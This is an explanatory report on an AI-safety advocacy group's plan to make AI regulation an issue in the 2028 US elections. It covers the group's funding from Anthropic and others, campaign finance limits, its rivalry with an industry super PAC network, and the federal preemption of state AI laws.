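# Public First Action's plan to make AI regulation an issue in the 2028 US elections

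## What Public First Action announced and who is behind it

Public First Action is an American advocacy group that campaigns for safeguards on artificial intelligence. In November 2026, within a week of that year's midterm elections, it announced a plan to make AI regulation a central issue in the 2028 US elections, from the presidential race to those for state legislatures. For 2027, the group wants Congress to pass AI laws that leave states free to make their own. It also intends to oppose the technology industry's political campaigns and back candidates who favour safeguards. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded the group in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given it $40 million.

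Public First Action and its affiliated political committees set out the plan in a memo. A short article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) (in English, "Anthropic is preparing a political campaign against Big Tech before the US elections"), describes the memo in a few paragraphs, almost entirely in paraphrase. Any English wording of the memo based on this article is therefore a translation of a translation, which is good enough for listing the memo's aims but less reliable for judging its tone.

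### What is in the memo

The most concrete part of the plan is the list of races Public First Action means to influence, which are those for president, the House and Senate, governor, state attorney general and the state legislatures. The winners write, sign or enforce the country's AI rules, and state officials have lately been more active than federal ones. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to soften its reporting requirements and penalties, according to a CNBC report on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over alleged harm to minors, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

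Much of the list is older than the memo. By February 2026 the group had written a questionnaire for House, Senate, governor and attorney general candidates, which Axios described in *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). It covered transparency, child protection, AI's effects on work, national security, whistleblower protection, and how Washington and the states should divide the governing of AI. The memo adds the state legislatures and the presidency. The presidency is the bigger step because the group, founded in 2025, has never worked in a presidential election.

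Public First Action's legislative goal for 2027 is a set of federal AI laws that would preserve the states' right to introduce their own rules. The group and its opponents disagree most openly about this right. The article gives no other details of the proposed laws, such as which companies they would bind, what duties they would impose, or who would enforce them.

In 2027, Public First Action aims to support candidates who stand for AI safety, although no regular congressional election falls in that year. The article does not explain the timing. The group presumably plans to make early endorsements and help people prepare for the 2028 primaries, and perhaps to support candidates in the occasional special election.

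The memo is most combative about countering the industry's political campaigns. It argues that supporters of regulation must be ready to oppose, discredit and eventually defeat the campaigns that technology companies pay for. It singles out Leading the Future, the largest of the political committees that favour fast AI development and light regulation. The memo calls the committee's midterm results a serious failure, but warns supporters of regulation not to relax, because a weaker Leading the Future does not mean that Big Tech has given up. The warning has some basis. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) notes that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a separate committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, which works partly against state AI rules.

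The verdict on Leading the Future comes from its direct competitor, and it matches what Public First told reporters straight after the vote, when it described "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The public record supports part of it. The network lost its biggest bet in a competitive general election race, for a Senate seat in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Hashim and Irwin found that it had also reported no new donations for the quarter before the election. But the industry's opponents lost some of the races they paid for too. Stan cites a tally of the closest races by the magazine Fortune in which most of the Republicans whom either side backed lost, and Public First's own most expensive candidate, Alex Bores, had lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June.

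How much money Leading the Future has left is a matter of some confusion. The ixbt article puts it at $30 million "now", meaning early November, without making clear whether the figure comes from the memo. Other accounts put it lower:

| Date | Money Leading the Future held | Account |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million | Axios, from a federal filing |
| 14 October 2026 | $23.82 million | Libnanews, from a federal filing |
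| After the vote of 3 November | just over $20 million | Stan |
| 10 November 2026 | $30 million | ixbt.com |

The June figure comes from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) and the October figure from Libnanews' *Primazia democrática de 2028* (2026). With no large new gift on record, the main committee is unlikely to have gained $10 million in the week after an election. Either the $30 million figure is old, or it includes money in the network's other committees. The lower figures are better supported for the main committee alone. By those figures, the rival that the memo warns against has about a third less money than the $30 million figure suggests.

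The article does not identify who wrote the memo or give its date, but the memo assesses the midterm results, so it must have been written between the vote on 3 November and the article's publication on the 10th. The article also does not explain how ixbt.com learned of the memo, or whether Public First Action published it or someone passed it to the press. The Russian term, *sluzhebnaya zapiska*, usually means an internal office note, but American campaign groups often write post-election "memos" for reporters and donors, so the term does little to show whether this one was meant to stay internal.

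The article gives no budget, target states or candidates' names, and no order of priority among the six kinds of office. These omissions affect how seriously to take the plan, because a group can list both a presidential campaign and a few dozen state legislative races without spending anything, but running them takes quite different amounts of money and staff.

### The group and its committees

Former US Representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, announced a nonprofit and two fundraising committees, one for each party, in late 2025. They presented the project as a counterweight to the AI industry's political money, especially Leading the Future, which had launched a few months earlier with about $100 million. They aimed to raise $50 million and elect candidates who would resist anyone using money to escape reasonable AI rules. The Hill quoted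 their press release, and Slashdot republished the passage in *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*.

That arrangement follows from American law, which treats the two kinds of organisation differently. Public First Action is an advocacy nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. Such a group may lobby for laws and do some election work, and it generally does not have to name its donors. A super PAC (PAC stands for "political action committee") may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt candidates, as long as it gives them no money and does not coordinate with their campaigns. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes how super PACs have become a major force in American elections since the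 Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*.

A 501(c)(4) can also give money to a super PAC, whose report then names the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Critics call this "dark money". *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes this complaint about Public First Action in particular. It compares Public First Action with two nonprofits on other sides of the debate, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action. All three keep their donors private, but at the time of writing only Public First Action passed money on to super PACs.

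There are now three affiliated super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, according to Citation Needed, a project by Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending. Defending Our Values supports Republicans. The third, Public First, works with both parties. The name is confusing because the founders originally gave it to their nonprofit and journalists often use it for the whole network. A report that "Public First" bought an advertisement may refer to the nonprofit or any of the three super PACs.

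Separate committees for each party make practical sense because a candidate in a Republican primary has little use for help from a committee that also supports Democrats, and vice versa. In February 2026, Defending Our Values was advertising for Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, Axios reported. The nonprofit itself also announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI guardrails, with advertisements featuring Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, among others, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

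The group's policy demands are more modest than its opponents sometimes suggest. Its stated mission, quoted in Transformer, is to "educate Americans on key AI issues" and to advance a policy agenda that supports safeguards. It wants the companies that build the most capable models (frontier developers) to be more open about what they are building and how they manage the risks. It favours export controls on advanced AI chips and has fought attempts in Washington to cancel state AI laws. Neither the launch announcement nor the ixbt article mentions a halt to AI development.

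### What "linked to Anthropic" means

News reports routinely describe Public First Action as linked to Anthropic or backed by it, and the documented link is money. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million on 21 July, according to Libnanews. The terms of the February gift bar its use to influence elections, as Transformer reported in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. People at the company have also donated personally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026), and executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that the Public First super PAC raised in the second quarter of 2026, by Axios' count. But Anthropic did not found the group and is not its only backer. At the end of June, Public First Action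 put its total at more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic's disclosed gifts at that point came to a quarter of that. The ixbt headline presents Anthropic itself as preparing the campaign, but the article attributes the plan to an organisation "linked" to the company. Anthropic does have its own 2028 project, separate from the memo, a "presidential engagement" effort to advise candidates in both parties on AI policy, which Forlini (2026) described in October in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*.

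It is harder to settle whether money amounts to influence. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, makes no exception for donors who ask for regulation. It groups Anthropic with OpenAI and the investors behind Leading the Future as a small set of donors whose profits depend on how the government regulates AI, and it counts more than $180 million in gifts from them to political organisations ahead of the 2026 midterms. The concern is reasonable even to a reader who likes Public First Action's policies, because a large company can often bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small one. Its call for regulation may be sincere and still serve its business. None of this shows that Anthropic chose the targets in the memo. But Public First Action describes itself as the public's answer to industry money, and that description needs a qualification because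 a good part of its own money comes from the industry.

### Leading the Future and the quarrel over state laws

Leading the Future is a super PAC with a network structured much like Public First's. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones, while a nonprofit, Build American AI, advocates publicly for its cause. Its leaders also come from both parties. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, Zac Moffatt co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Andrew Cuomo and Chuck Schumer. Vlasto is also a spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which had already shown how a young industry could spend heavily to make legislators wary of regulating it.

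Leading the Future's biggest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Early supporters included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity, as Fortune (2025) reported at the launch. Leading the Future's central organisation is a super PAC, so it must report these gifts, which makes it more open about its donors than Public First Action.

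Leading the Future's backers hold that AI will bring abundance. Gage writes that they also believe regulation protects established companies from newcomers and helps China, and that a single federal law should replace the states' various rules. They do not oppose all regulation. After Hochul's changes brought the RAISE Act closer to a similar California law, Leading the Future supported the final version, but it continued to oppose Bores, who had backed the stricter one.

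They want preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Preemption appeals to AI companies because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has been slow to write AI rules, so removing state rules first could leave nothing in their place.

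Congress came close to that outcome in 2025. In May, the industry's allies added a clause to a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own rules on AI models for ten years. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that draws on Politico, treats the attempt as the event that prompted the opposition to organise. The dates are consistent with this account, as Leading the Future appeared in August, the month after the vote, and Carson and Stewart announced their network before the end of the year.

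After that vote, President Trump ordered officials to draft proposals for a uniform federal policy that would override conflicting state laws. The resulting National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence recommends legislation in seven areas, including child protection and the preemption of certain state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, has complained that state laws are "hurting innovation".

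Public First Action's position on preemption is less fixed than the memo suggests. Carson, one of the group's founders, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order", according to the report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The group has also praised a bill from the other side of the preemption dispute. Its first advertisement, in Tennessee in February 2026, praised two bills by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, including the TRUMP America AI Act. That bill seeks to write into law the president's call for a national framework, which came from an executive order directed against state AI laws, as Axios pointed out. In the memo, at least as ixbt.com renders it, the group wants federal laws and wants the states to keep their power to legislate, and it gives no conditions for accepting preemption.

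## Raising the money and the limits on how it may be spent

The source of Public First Action's money determines how the group may spend it. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates for Congress or the presidency. The ban also covers donations for recounts and leftover campaign debts, according to Akin's *The Votes Are In, But The Asks Aren't Over* (2026), a law firm's guide for political donors. An individual can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. Advocacy nonprofits and super PACs can accept donations of any size, so the largest donors on both sides of the AI dispute give to them.

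Besides funding Public First Action, Anthropic lobbies and has its own political committee. It reported $1.56 million in lobbying expenses in a filing posted in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), much less than it has given Public First Action. In the same month it registered the committee, AnthroPAC, which may give directly to candidates because its money comes from employees, who can each contribute up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

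### Anthropic's two gifts

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action. The company wrote that the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It did not mention any limit on using the gift in elections, and reporters understandably assumed that the money could be used for them. *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Birnbaum), published by Bloomberg, presented the gift as help for congressional candidates against Leading the Future.

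About two months later, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law on political contributions by government contractors. In response, a spokesperson disclosed for the first time that the company had barred Public First Action from using the money to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier stories. Transformer argued that the mistake had probably helped the group, because other donors and nervous politicians could believe that one of the richest AI companies was ready to pay for campaigns.

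On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, this time stating the terms at once. It wrote that both gifts were solely for education and policy work and that Public First Action could not use either to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

The July wording is broader than the spokesperson's, which covered only federal elections. The difference matters because the group's first advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn while she was running for governor of Tennessee. According to Birnbaum, the nonprofit was to run them itself rather than through a super PAC. If the February terms covered only federal races, Anthropic's money could have paid for them. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that the spokesperson was answering a question about federal law and so mentioned only federal elections. But outsiders cannot check this, because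 Anthropic's announcements only summarise the terms.

### The ban on federal contractors

A company that holds or is negotiating a federal contract may not make political contributions in federal elections, including to super PACs. The rule is meant to stop companies from paying politicians for government business. It very probably covered Anthropic at the time of the first gift. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly citing a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. A direct gift to one of the Public First super PACs would therefore have been legally risky, while a gift to the nonprofit for education was not a campaign contribution. Anthropic's posts give no reason for the restriction, which may owe as much to this law as to any reluctance to take part in elections.

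Soon afterwards, it became less clear whether the ban applied to Anthropic. Also in February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. The company acknowledged both actions in its share prospectus, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The ban depends on whether a company has federal contracts, and an order to stop using a product does not necessarily end every contract for it. Unless Anthropic had no contracts left by July, it needed at least the federal limits on its second gift; if it had none, it accepted all the limits voluntarily.

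The ban does not cover a contractor's employees, who may give their own money. Transformer reported that the search company Perplexity, also a government contractor, gave $100,000 to the super PAC Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. Anthropic's arrangement is more cautious than Perplexity's.

### How much election work the nonprofit may do

A second limit applies to all of Public First Action's money. Under the tax rules for a 501(c)(4), the group may not make supporting or opposing candidates its "primary" activity. Lawyers have usually taken this to mean that election work must stay below half of total spending, though Transformer cautioned that the group might have to spend much less than that. Grants to a super PAC count as election work, but lobbying, polling and policy advertisements generally do not.

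A policy advertisement can look very much like an election advertisement. In one, Public First Action told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so it does not necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes, but it could easily have won Gottheimer some votes. The restriction on Anthropic's money clearly rules out paying for an advertisement that says "vote for Gottheimer", but it is much less clear that it rules out one praising him in an election year. That depends on how Anthropic's agreement with the group defines "influence", which the company has not explained.

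The same doubt applies to the nonprofit's $15 million project for Republicans, which it announced four days before Anthropic's second gift. More than $7 million of it was for advertising, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The rest included polling of conservatives, which is ordinary policy work. No public record shows which donors paid for which part.

### How a restricted gift can free other money

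A donor's restriction applies only to the money that donor gives, not to money the recipient already had.

Suppose a nonprofit called Lantern has $10 million from donors who set no conditions. It plans to spend $6 million on public education and give $4 million to a super PAC. A company then gives it another $6 million, on condition that none of it goes to elections. Lantern uses the company's money for the education programme, which leaves all of its original $10 million free for other uses.

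Lantern still cannot give all of that to the super PAC. If election work must stay under half of its total budget, which is now $16 million, the most it can give is just under $8 million. Before the company's gift, its budget was $10 million and the limit was just under $5 million. The gift therefore both covered a bill that Lantern would otherwise have paid and raised the legal limit. Lantern can now almost double its election spending, from $4 million to nearly $8 million, without using any of the company's money for elections.

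The gift frees no money for elections if Lantern adds it to its education programme, spending $12 million on education and the same $4 million as before on elections. It also frees none if Lantern's other donors have imposed the same restriction, because Lantern then has no money it can move. A donor can guard against the switch by requiring the nonprofit to keep up its own education spending. Anthropic has announced no such condition.

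Public First Action had much more money than it needed for its transfers to super PACs in the first half of 2026. Transformer calculated that it had given them at least $5.5 million by April, and Axios reported that it gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter, for a total of roughly $15 million. If the group did raise more than $80 million, as it claims, and most of the $60 million that did not come from Anthropic was unrestricted, it could have made those transfers without Anthropic's gift and stayed well within the half-spending limit. The gift may still have let the group spend more on all its activities, and it probably attracted other donors, which no restriction on its use can prevent.

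### From the super PAC to the advertisement

Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First, the super PAC that works with both parties, on 4 May 2026. The date comes from the committee's report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), as described in the South Korean newspaper article *앤트로픽 CEO, ‘AI 규제’ 슈퍼팩에 거액 기부* (장, 2026). Five other Anthropic employees gave a combined $2,154,900 in the same quarter. Together, the six supplied more than 90% of the roughly $3.4 million the committee raised that quarter.

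Public First transferred almost all of this money, $3.3 million, to Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC, which was spending heavily on Alex Bores' campaign for Congress in New York. Donors had given to a committee for both parties, but their money went to the Democratic one. The transfer was legal and both committees reported it, but the list of Amodei's donations doesn't show it.

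Amodei's gift was personal, like those of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to Leading the Future. OpenAI says it is not involved in the midterms, and Transformer pointed out that Brockman's giving in a "personal capacity" makes that position easier to maintain. Amodei's gift helps Anthropic in the same way, because its chief executive can openly spend his own money in ways the company has promised not to spend its $40 million. Both executives lead companies whose business depends on the rules in dispute.

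A super PAC reports all its receipts and payments on one regular form, as Mondaq's *Navigating 2026 Compliance* explains. When it buys an advertisement for or against a federal candidate, it must also file a separate report within 48 hours, or 24 hours when the election is near. For example, AFP Action, a conservative super PAC, reported on 7 October that it had spent $262,500 two days earlier on canvassing in Alaska's Senate race (*24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026). Its treasurer had to give the name and address of the firm it paid, the purpose, the candidate, and the group's running total for the race, about $6.7 million.

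The treasurer also signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the group did not cooperate or consult with any candidate or party, or act at their request or suggestion. The law bans this kind of coordination. A super PAC may use a candidate's website to build an advertisement, but it may not ask the campaign manager which message to use. Proving a breach is hard because the evidence is usually a private conversation. Transformer noted that a watchdog had raised concerns about possible illegal coordination between Bores' campaign and DREAM NYC, a New York super PAC outside the Public First network.

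In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down limits on how much a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates, as The New Republic's *Dems and GOP Differ in One Big Way* (2026) reported. Parties can accept much larger gifts than candidates can, so a rich individual can now pay, through a party, for advertising that a candidate helps to plan. Super PACs are still banned from coordinating with candidates. The decision makes parties more useful to large donors, and Public First's committees will compete with parties for money in 2028.

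### Separate rules in the states

The FEC's rules cover only federal offices. Half the offices in the memo are state offices (governor, attorney general and state legislator), and each state has its own rules on who may give to those campaigns and what donors must reveal.

Maryland's disclosure rules could undo the privacy that a 501(c)(4) enjoys under federal law. According to *Soros-Funded PAC Disclosed $122 Million in a Maryland Filing* (Phillips, 2026), certain nonprofits must register there after spending more than $6,000 on state politics in an election cycle. They must then identify donors of $10,000 or more, going back two years. The first Maryland report from the investor George Soros' Democracy PAC listed a single payment of $1.5 million, but also $122 million in gifts to the national organisation, with no sign that the donors had intended any of it for Maryland. If the same rule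 applied to Public First Action, even a small campaign in the state could expose donors who gave expecting to remain anonymous. The group would have to warn them, stay out of Maryland, or find another way to pay for the campaign.

California lets companies give money directly to political parties, which federal law forbids. Days before the November election, Anthropic gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout work in the state, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), which cites a New York Post report on a state filing. The California Democratic Party received $525,000, a statewide turnout group $150,000, and local Democratic organisations in five counties $45,000 each. A party spokeswoman said the money would help elect Democrats "up and down the ballot".

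Public First Action's best-known donor paid for one party's turnout efforts a few days before a national vote. The payment was separate from the donor's gifts to Public First Action and does not break their terms, but it shows that those terms do not reflect a general policy of staying out of elections. It may also make Public First Action's work harder, because the group needs Republicans to believe that it is bipartisan.

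### How much money there is, and who else gave it

The documented payments are as follows. They leave out gifts to the nonprofit from donors it has not named.

| When (2026) | From | To | Amount | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million, restricted | Anthropic |
| By April | Public First Action | Its super PACs | At least $5.5 million | Transformer |
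| 4 May | Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million | 장 |
| April–June | Five other Anthropic employees | Public First super PAC | $2.15 million | 장 |
| April–June | Public First super PAC | Jobs and Democracy | $3.3 million | Axios |
| April–June | Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy | Nearly $10 million | Axios |
| 21 July | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million, restricted | Anthropic |

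Axios reported that $20 million of the $80 million the group claimed had come in within ten days, and a person familiar with the matter said none of this came from Anthropic. The founders attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. Anthropic's July gift would bring the total to more than $100 million, but outsiders cannot verify that figure, and it is unclear what it covers. Carson, the group's Democratic co-founder, had earlier spoken of nearly $50 million. Transformer asked whether he meant the nonprofit or the super PACs, and a spokesperson did not answer.

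The named donors account for only a small part of this money. The super PACs' first reports list six people who gave directly, including Jan Leike, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, and Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic researcher. The largest gift, $500,000, came from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who told Transformer that Leading the Future had "motivated me in particular". If the $80 million figure is accurate, more than $50 million came from donors the public cannot identify. Some may work for AI companies, and others may have no stake in the industry.

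Using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard" to Cohen, and the figures support that. Popular Information's *PopInfo Weekly* (2026) counted $1.4 billion in midterm spending from nonprofits that do not have to disclose their donors, more than six times the level of 2018. The practice is still awkward for Public First Action, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and could legally publish the names of its large donors.

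The amount the network had left after the midterms is harder to establish. At the end of June its three super PACs held about $2.1 million, of which Jobs and Democracy had $1.3 million. These balances are a poor guide to the network's strength because the nonprofit can refill the committees when it chooses. Akin's *Compliance Reminder* (2026) gives deadlines of 3 December for the super PACs' reports covering the period to 23 November and 31 January 2027 for their year-end reports. The nonprofit, which can hold far larger sums, does not have to file these reports. Whatever remains of the restricted $40 million could pay for the push for a federal law in 2027 but not for the super PACs' work in the 2028 races.

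### Is Anthropic buying rules that suit it?

Regulatory capture ordinarily means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, used the phrase against Anthropic in October 2025 in a slightly different sense. According to The Decoder, he accused the company of using exaggerated warnings to win rules that would hurt start-ups. He was criticizing its support for SB 53, a California law that requires transparency and whistleblower protection from large AI developers.

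Amodei replied that SB 53 applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In its February post, Anthropic argued more broadly that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

Amodei has the stronger argument on SB 53. Anthropic reported more than $16 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026), an Italian account of its stock market filing, so the law applies to it. A company with ten employees and no revenue is exempt. But in July Anthropic went much further, calling for compulsory testing of dangerous models, independent evaluation, strict security and government power to block a release. These duties would apply to frontier developers, not ordinary start-ups. A young company trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to meet them as it got close, so any protection the rules gave Anthropic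 would be against that kind of challenger.

The reply about scrutiny is true, but wider scrutiny could also help Anthropic against its rivals. In a filing quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors". A law that made everyone disclose the same things would remove that disadvantage.

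Some of Anthropic's other policies would bring it no scrutiny. It wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy some of its abilities cheaply. Both policies can be defended on grounds of national security, but they also hold back competitors, mainly Chinese ones, and burden Anthropic very little.

Lansing makes a different criticism, that Anthropic supports regulation only if it can choose the regulation. The company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the weaker SB 53. Lansing cites an October 2026 Politico report that Anthropic was quietly pitching its own bill to members of Congress. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic wants to shape the rules, as most companies do, but weak evidence of its motives, because a company that sincerely wanted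 good rules would also oppose bills it thought badly written and propose others.

Campaign Legal Center's objection applies whatever the donors' motives. It argues that a few rich donors drown out everyone else and that industries "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". It proposes stronger disclosure, better enforcement of the coordination ban and, eventually, an end to unlimited spending. Its study describes the donors, including Anthropic, as openly trying to elect candidates who will advance their policies. That description fits Amodei's $1 million but not the stated terms of the company's $40 million, although the example of Lantern shows why those terms are only a partial answer.

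Anthropic's spending supports some public concerns about AI more than others. In February, Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so it could argue that the public agrees with it. But Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed AI data centres in their area. Anthropic needs many data centres, and they are missing from the policy priorities it listed when it announced its first gift. Voters' other worries about AI may be just as strong, but no company is willing to spend $40 million on them.

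In the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, September 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn of AI's possible harms, and questioned how independent those organisations are. This is a fair objection to treating their warnings as independent of Anthropic's. But the allies' funding is not funding from Anthropic itself, and its source does not make the warnings wrong.

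Anthropic has also told investors that its political activity may hurt its business. In the filing it made public in late October, it wrote that it would "likely continue" to take part in politics through contributions and support for political organisations. It warned that this could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions, and that the rules it advocated could slow its growth relative to competitors. Companies use this part of a filing to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they have no reason to include how regulation might help them. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects its campaign to hurt it overall.

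Anthropic's actions in the summer are better evidence of its motives. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. The next month it still asked for governments to be able to block dangerous models, a power that could be used against its own products again. A company interested only in protecting its sales would have had good reason to drop the idea. However, the bill it was pitching in October would reportedly let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing "more than 50 people", a high bar that Anthropic itself had proposed.

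## Winning a federal law in 2027 that leaves state laws standing

Public First Action wants Congress to pass AI laws in 2027, before the elections it hopes to influence. The ixbt.com article doesn't explain this order, but there are some plausible reasons. A 2027 vote would put every member of Congress on record, which campaigners could use in 2028. Compromise is also easier before a presidential race dominates politics in Washington. The group can also spend Anthropic's restricted gifts on arguing for a bill, but not on electing anyone.

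The plan is also meant to defend state AI rules. States have written most of the country's AI rules, and the industry's allies have been trying to cancel them since 2025. A federal law that expressly protected state rules would make that much harder.

### The votes in Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, with three seats missing from the count. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

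| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill before it can pass it by a simple majority. Leading the Future made this its message after the midterms. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," its spokesman Jesse Hunt said in a statement published by NDTV Profit, which pointed out that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill far more easily than supporters can pass one. This also protects state laws, because a bill cancelling them would now have to pass a Democratic House. Public First Action therefore starts 2027 in a strong position to block bills it opposes, but a much weaker one to pass those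 it supports.

A bill that clears the Senate goes to President Trump, whose administration has opposed even modest state rules. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But in May the administration was considering a system in which the government would clear some frontier models before release, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump might accept some federal duties for AI companies, but he seems less likely to sign a law that also leaves every stricter state rule in force.

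Supporters could try to avoid a veto by attaching their bill to one that the president would find hard to reject, such as the annual defence bill. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying this with limits on chip exports, with support from their House leaders. The method works equally well for opponents of state laws, who had tried it a year earlier.

Democrats could also lose months of 2027 to a dispute among themselves over which committee handles a bill. Lau and colleagues reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

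### Floors, ceilings and the choices between them

If a state requires AI companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and Congress passes a law that gives them 15 days, the wording of the federal law decides whether the state's deadline still applies.

If the federal law is a floor, the state keeps its 72-hour deadline. Companies must meet that deadline there and the federal 15-day deadline everywhere else. The federal deadline would override a state's 30-day deadline, because the state's rule is weaker.

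If the law is a ceiling, the 72-hour rule is void and companies have 15 days in every state. No state can shorten that deadline, even after a delay causes harm.

Congress can also preempt state laws on some subjects and leave others to the states. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could not then adopt the 72-hour deadline unless Congress removed incident reporting from that list. The state could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for its own purchases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

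The last choice is to trade some state powers for stronger federal rules. Congress might replace the 72-hour deadline with its own 15-day deadline but also put inspectors inside AI companies, who could learn of an incident the same day. Or it could apply the 72-hour deadline to the whole country, and the state would lose very little. The risk is that a later administration neglects the federal rules when the states can no longer act.

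If the federal law is a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are stronger than it. A state might require reports within 72 hours only when someone has died, while the federal rule allows 15 days but also covers stolen models and failed safeguards. Unless Congress says how to compare such rules, or lets both apply, the courts will have to decide which is stronger.

Congress could also say nothing about preemption. Federal law would then override a state rule only where the two conflict. A company can obey both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so the state's rule would probably stay in force.

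### Attempts to block state laws since 2025

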